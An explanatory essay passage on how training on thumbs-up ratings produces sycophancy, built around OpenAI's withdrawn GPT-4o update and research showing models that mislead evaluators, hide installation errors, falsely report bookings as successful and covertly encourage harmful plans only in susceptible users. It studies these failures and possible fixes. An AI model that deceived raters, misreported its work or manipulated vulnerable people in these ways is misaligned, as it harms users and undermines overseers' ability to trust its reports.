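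OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, as did an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for some time, but its launch review had no test for it. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

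The A/B test was a weak check on a model trained this way. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on all of these, whether or not its replies are good.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

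### Approval as evidence of benefit

A reward based on thumbs ratings contains a simple human model, in which people are more likely to approve of a reply the more it benefits them. That model is reasonable when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula and can see at once whether it works, but less so when they can't tell whether the reply is right or would rather hear something other than the right answer.

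Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is sound, and it isn't. The assistant can give a correct but unwelcome reply or a flattering wrong one. One user in ten can check the reply, and these users approve only of the correct one. The other nine approve of the flattering reply 90% of the time and of the correct one 60% of the time.

| Reply | Approval from users who can check | Approval from the others | Overall approval |
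|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and unwelcome | 100% | 60% | 64% |
| Wrong and flattering | 0% | 90% | 81% |

An assistant trained on these ratings learns to give the wrong reply. If c is the share of users who can check, the two replies get equal approval when c + 0.6(1 − c) = 0.9(1 − c), or when c is about 23%. Below that, the wrong reply gets more approval. Even the users who can't check approve of an unwelcome reply more often than not, so the users in this example aren't foolish.

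Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem. A million of them would measure the 81% and the 64% more precisely but leave their order unchanged, so the AI would only become more confident in the wrong answer, as in the example of the short-sighted walker.

The same numbers show how OpenAI's suspicion about its primary reward could be right. An imperfect primary reward might score the correct reply only 0.1 higher than the wrong one on average, while the thumbs data score it 0.17 lower. If the thumbs data have weight t and the primary reward has weight 1 − t, the correct reply scores higher overall only when 0.1(1 − t) > 0.17t, or when t is below 37%. A developer who raised t from 30% to 40% would flip the model's preferred reply, even though the users had not changed.

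### More convincing without being more correct

Outsiders can't inspect GPT-4o's training, but researchers had already studied parts of this problem in smaller models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

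The experiments used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

For the questions, the researchers tried two rewards. One came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models and pick the better one. The other imitated people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For programming, the researchers first watched how evaluators checked a program. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

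Then 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' opinions considerably:

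| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the trained model failing on different problems. The evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

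Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence, such as statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass.

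The programming reward was a good model of evaluators' judgements. Its correlation with them was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 for true correctness. For the same reason, it was a worse training target than true correctness, because it rewarded programs only for passing the kind of check that people make. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models did become more correct, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

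These evaluators were paid to find errors and could consult the passage or run the program. A chat user who clicks a thumbs-up usually has less reason to look for mistakes. But the evaluators' time limits were short, and people with more time or better tools might have caught more errors.

### Work that the rater doesn't see

Even a careful rater would miss some errors, because an assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of the rater's sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person rating such an assistant as Boltzmann-rational, but with preferences that depend on what the rater believes happened.

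In the main example, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or it can suppress error messages. If the log shows nothing, the rater has to guess whether the installation failed with its errors hidden or the assistant never attempted it.

An example with invented values shows how training can favour suppression. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success is worth 6 points. A visible failure is worth −5 and a hidden one −6, because the user has to discover the hidden error. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. A trusting rater who sees a silent log thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the outcome at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

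| Assistant's method | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---:|---:|
| Show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |

Training on this rater's preferences teaches the assistant to hide errors. A more suspicious rater would prevent this, but only if they believed that a log with no error messages hid a failure more than 5/6 of the time.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant turns on long, detailed logs, which the user dislikes. A rater who assumes that no message means no work was done will reward the assistant for producing the logs anyway. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

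They prove that at least one of these two problems must occur whenever training on partial views leads to a worse policy than the best one. (The theorem assumes that each situation always looks the same to the rater and that the truly best policy doesn't also look best.) The argument starts from an identity:

J_seen(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

J(π) is the true average value of policy π, and J_seen(π) is its average value according to the rater. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened, and E⁻ is the average amount by which they underestimate it. The trained policy looks better to the rater than the best policy but is worse, so J_seen(π) − J(π) is larger for the trained policy. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so the trained policy must have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both. If E⁺ is larger, the policy has gained by making the rater overestimate its work, which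 Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. If E⁻ is smaller, it has given up true value to reduce the rater's underestimation, which they call overjustification.

The definition of deceptive inflation says nothing about intent. An assistant can meet it simply because training kept whatever made the log look good.

### Treating susceptible users differently

An assistant trained on user approval can also learn to treat people differently, because a conversation contains clues about the person who will rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its conversations and trained it on them.

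In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ignore the error, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel. In another setting, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up when it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them.

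Users would probably not all reward a therapist for bad advice, so the researchers then made only some of them susceptible. Even when these were only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

A made-up example shows why such a small group can matter. The susceptible 2% approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 20% of the time, while the other 98% approve of encouragement 5% of the time and of sound advice 80% of the time. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice has an approval rate of 78.8%. One that encourages everyone gets 6.7%, so training would soon remove this behavior. One that encourages only the susceptible users gets 80.2%, which is 1.4 percentage points more than sound advice for everyone. An A/B test that measured only average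 approval would show this as a small improvement.

Standard tests didn't reveal the problem. After training with a group of users in which 2% were susceptible, the assistant scored no differently from the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests don't contain the clues the assistant had learned to respond to.

The susceptible users were language models prompted to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do so. Their background descriptions also made them easy to recognise by implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't rely on this wording. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from such feedback. The experiment is a reason to look closely at memory, which OpenAI had also mentioned,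 because an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more clues about what each user likes to hear. OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o singled out particular users.

### Flattery in later models

The problem continued after one update was withdrawn. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several with openly available weights. They measured how often a model explicitly endorsed what a user had done, excluding replies that took no clear position.

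On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions 47% more than people did. This appears to mean 47 percentage points, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%. That would put the models' rate at about 86%. On statements describing problematic conduct, such as deception or irresponsibility, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47%.

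The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top comment on each post said the poster was in the wrong, but the models disagreed 51% of the time. This number is harder to interpret because the models had to give a one-word verdict, and random verdicts would also have cleared about half of these people. To show a bias towards the user, one would also need to know how often the models blamed people whom the forum had cleared.

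These tests cover only models released up to the summer of 2025. They also can't show how much of the flattery came from approval data, because the companies trained these models in different ways and the researchers compared only the finished products.

### Whether flattery earns trust

Cheng and colleagues then examined what agreement does to the person receiving it. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the Reddit forum and read an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Half of the AIs in the live chats followed instructions to treat the person's actions as justified, and the other half to treat them as unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of the agreeable AI compared with the critical one, in points on scales of 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust):

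| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morality | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People therefore trusted the agreeable AI more, by a modest 6 to 9%. Its effect on their judgement was larger, especially for the imagined conflicts. They also failed to recognise its bias. Those who had the agreeable AI called it objective or fair about as often as those who had the critical one.

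In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement made people surer of themselves and less inclined to put things right. This matters for advisers designed to agree with people who feel sure, because the simulations of that design could not show agreement making someone surer of a mistake.

The experiments compared an AI that took the person's side with one that took the other side, and had no neutral AI. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from people disliking an AI that called their conduct unacceptable. An assistant that laid out both points of view might have earned as much trust as the one that sided with them. The live chats also concerned ambiguous disputes, in which some participants may have been in the right, and the researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards instead of what people later did.

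Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a larger version of the study in *Science*, under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 people. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, neither giving the agreeable reply a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that it came from an AI changed its effects. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred. A general warning about flattery may therefore achieve little.

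### Why companies still want the ratings

Approval data have advantages. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, and their ratings cost nothing to collect. The ratings also cover what people actually ask for, which a company's own test questions may miss. For example, OpenAI had not realised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A thumbs-down is particularly useful because, according to OpenAI, it usually means something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it recognised the problem.

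Paid raters are not a complete substitute, since the paid evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were still misled. One advantage of paid raters, as Williams and colleagues point out, is that a model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Repairing the reward

One repair is to remove the ratings that reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues had another language model discard conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead steered users away from making one, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the assistant's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated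 the problem.

The same finding suggests that the sycophancy tests OpenAI is adding to its launch review may miss some sycophantic models. The tests should catch a model that flatters everyone, as the April update did. But testers would need conversations that include the clues certain people give to find a model that flatters only those people. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's outputs on the kind of conversations used in training.

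Lang and colleagues instead tried correcting the human model by giving the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs about what a silent log means, to use in interpreting the ratings. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary training had gone wrong, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant continued to hide errors. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the ratings couldn't show how the rater would value each case. With real people, a designer would also have to find out what each rater believes.

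Better-informed ratings avoid some of that guesswork. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings from people with a partial view with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything, and letting raters question the AI about what it did. Giving raters more time may not be enough on its own. Wen and colleagues trained a model using judgements of arguments from people who had no time limit, and it still became much better at passing off wrong answers as correct. However, the model learned from an automatic imitation of those judgements, and may have exploited flaws in the imitation that the people didn't share.

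Assistance games would remove approval from the reward altogether, but designers would need to know each user's true goal during training.

In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the business plan example, the company could ask for a rating some months later. If half of the users who couldn't check the reply at first have found out by then whether it was right, 55% of all users can judge it. Approval of the correct reply rises to 82%, and approval of the flattering one falls to about 41%. The correct reply gets higher approval as long as at least about 15% of the users who couldn't check at first find out. That seems achievable for a business plan, but someone who took bad advice about a quarrel may never learn that an apology would have ended it.

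The result also depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the AI that took their side, so a company that counted return visits would reward flattery again. The company could instead ask users whether the plan worked or the quarrel ended. This would take longer and fewer people would answer, but it would come closer to measuring the benefit a thumbs-up was supposed to represent.
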